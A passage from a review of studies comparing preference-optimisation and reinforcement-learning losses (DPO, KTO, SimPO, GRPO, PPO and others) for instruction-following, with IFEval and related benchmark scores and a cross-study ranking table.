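| SimPO | 10,000 pairs | 54.0 ± 0.8% |
| KTO | 20,000 labelled answers | 54.0 ± 0.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 10,000 prompts and a reward model | 53.8 ± 0.7% |
| KTO | 1,871 selected answers | 57.3 ± 0.5% |

The three pairwise losses that collapsed in GAPO all improved the model slightly here. DPO leads KTO by 0.9 points, or about five of IFEval's 541 prompts. REINFORCE++ is the closest method to PPO in this comparison because it also learns from newly generated answers and a reward model, though it needs no value model.

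The choice of data made a bigger difference than the choice of loss. For the last row, Mistral wrote 54,236 answers, and three copies of Qwen3-8B rated them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. Yao and colleagues kept an answer as desirable only if all three ratings were high, and as undesirable only if all three were low. KTO scored 4.5 points higher on IFEval when trained on these answers than when trained on the same number of Mistral's answers chosen at random. None of the raters checked constraints, so the gain came from generally better feedback. Gains were smaller on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

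*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also finds small gains from pairwise losses. On IFEval with strict scoring, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.4% before training, 34.0% after DPO and 33.8% after SimPO. The starting score is less than half the score other studies measured for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, so the test setup may have been unusual.

### Other comparisons on constraint data

*Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) compares SFT with DPO on Mistral-7B, using instructions built by adding up to five constraints one at a time. SFT slightly lowered the average IFEval score, from 52.9 to 52.1, while DPO raised it to 55.2. But the DPO version also used curriculum learning, which orders the training examples by difficulty, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the DPO loss.

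When a program supplies the feedback, the comparison is usually between DPO and GRPO. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and verifiers for both and found that GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval. But each of their DPO pairs required an answer that met every constraint, and of the instructions that models answered perfectly, 54% had only one constraint and 2% had five. This requirement therefore probably left few hard instructions in the DPO data, just as strict filtering does in SFT data.

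Better preference pairs can remove this disadvantage. DPO trained on the Pareto comparisons of Yamashita and colleagues beat GRPO on one dataset. On that dataset, it also outscored POLPO on instructions with one or four constraints.

### Rankings across studies

Scores in the table below are comparable only within a row, because the tests and scoring rules differ. Only GAPO's two rows include PPO, DPO and KTO together.

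| Study and test | Training data | Source of feedback | Model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, IFEval-based | altered instructions | labels; reward models for PPO and GAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | GAPO 83.9, SFT 78.3, PPO 75.6, untrained 57.8, KTO 54.4, DPO 33.3 |
| Gu and colleagues, products | altered instructions | labels; reward models for PPO and GAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | GAPO 90.2, PPO 89.7, SFT 82.6, untrained 75.4, KTO 72.6, DPO 5.4 |
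| Huang and colleagues, SysBench | sampled answers; edited instructions for KTO and RPO | judge model | Llama-3.1-8B | RPO 67.1, KTO 63.3, DPO 62.5, SFT 56.4, untrained 52.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Multi-IF | same as above | judge model | Qwen2.5-72B | RPO 78.4, DPO 76.1, untrained 75.2, SFT 74.4, KTO 70.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, Seal-Tools | correct tool calls and altered copies | labels; reward model for PPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | KTO 89.8, untrained 37.3, PPO 2.2 |
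| Yao and colleagues, IFEval | general preference data | preference labels; reward model for REINFORCE++ | Mistral-7B | DPO 54.9, KTO 54.0, REINFORCE++ 53.8, untrained 52.7, SFT 52.3 |
| *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, IFEval | preference pairs | preference labels | Llama-3-8B | DPO 34.0, SimPO 33.8, untrained 32.4 |
| *Step-by-Step Mastery*, IFEval | instructions with added constraints | judge model | Mistral-7B | DPO 55.2, untrained 52.9, SFT 52.1 |
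| Pyatkin and colleagues, IFEval | prompts with one to five constraints | programs | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | GRPO 85.8, DPO 76.9 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, one to five constraints | sampled answers | programs | Qwen3-4B | POLPO 61.3, DPO 61.0, GRPO 57.1 |
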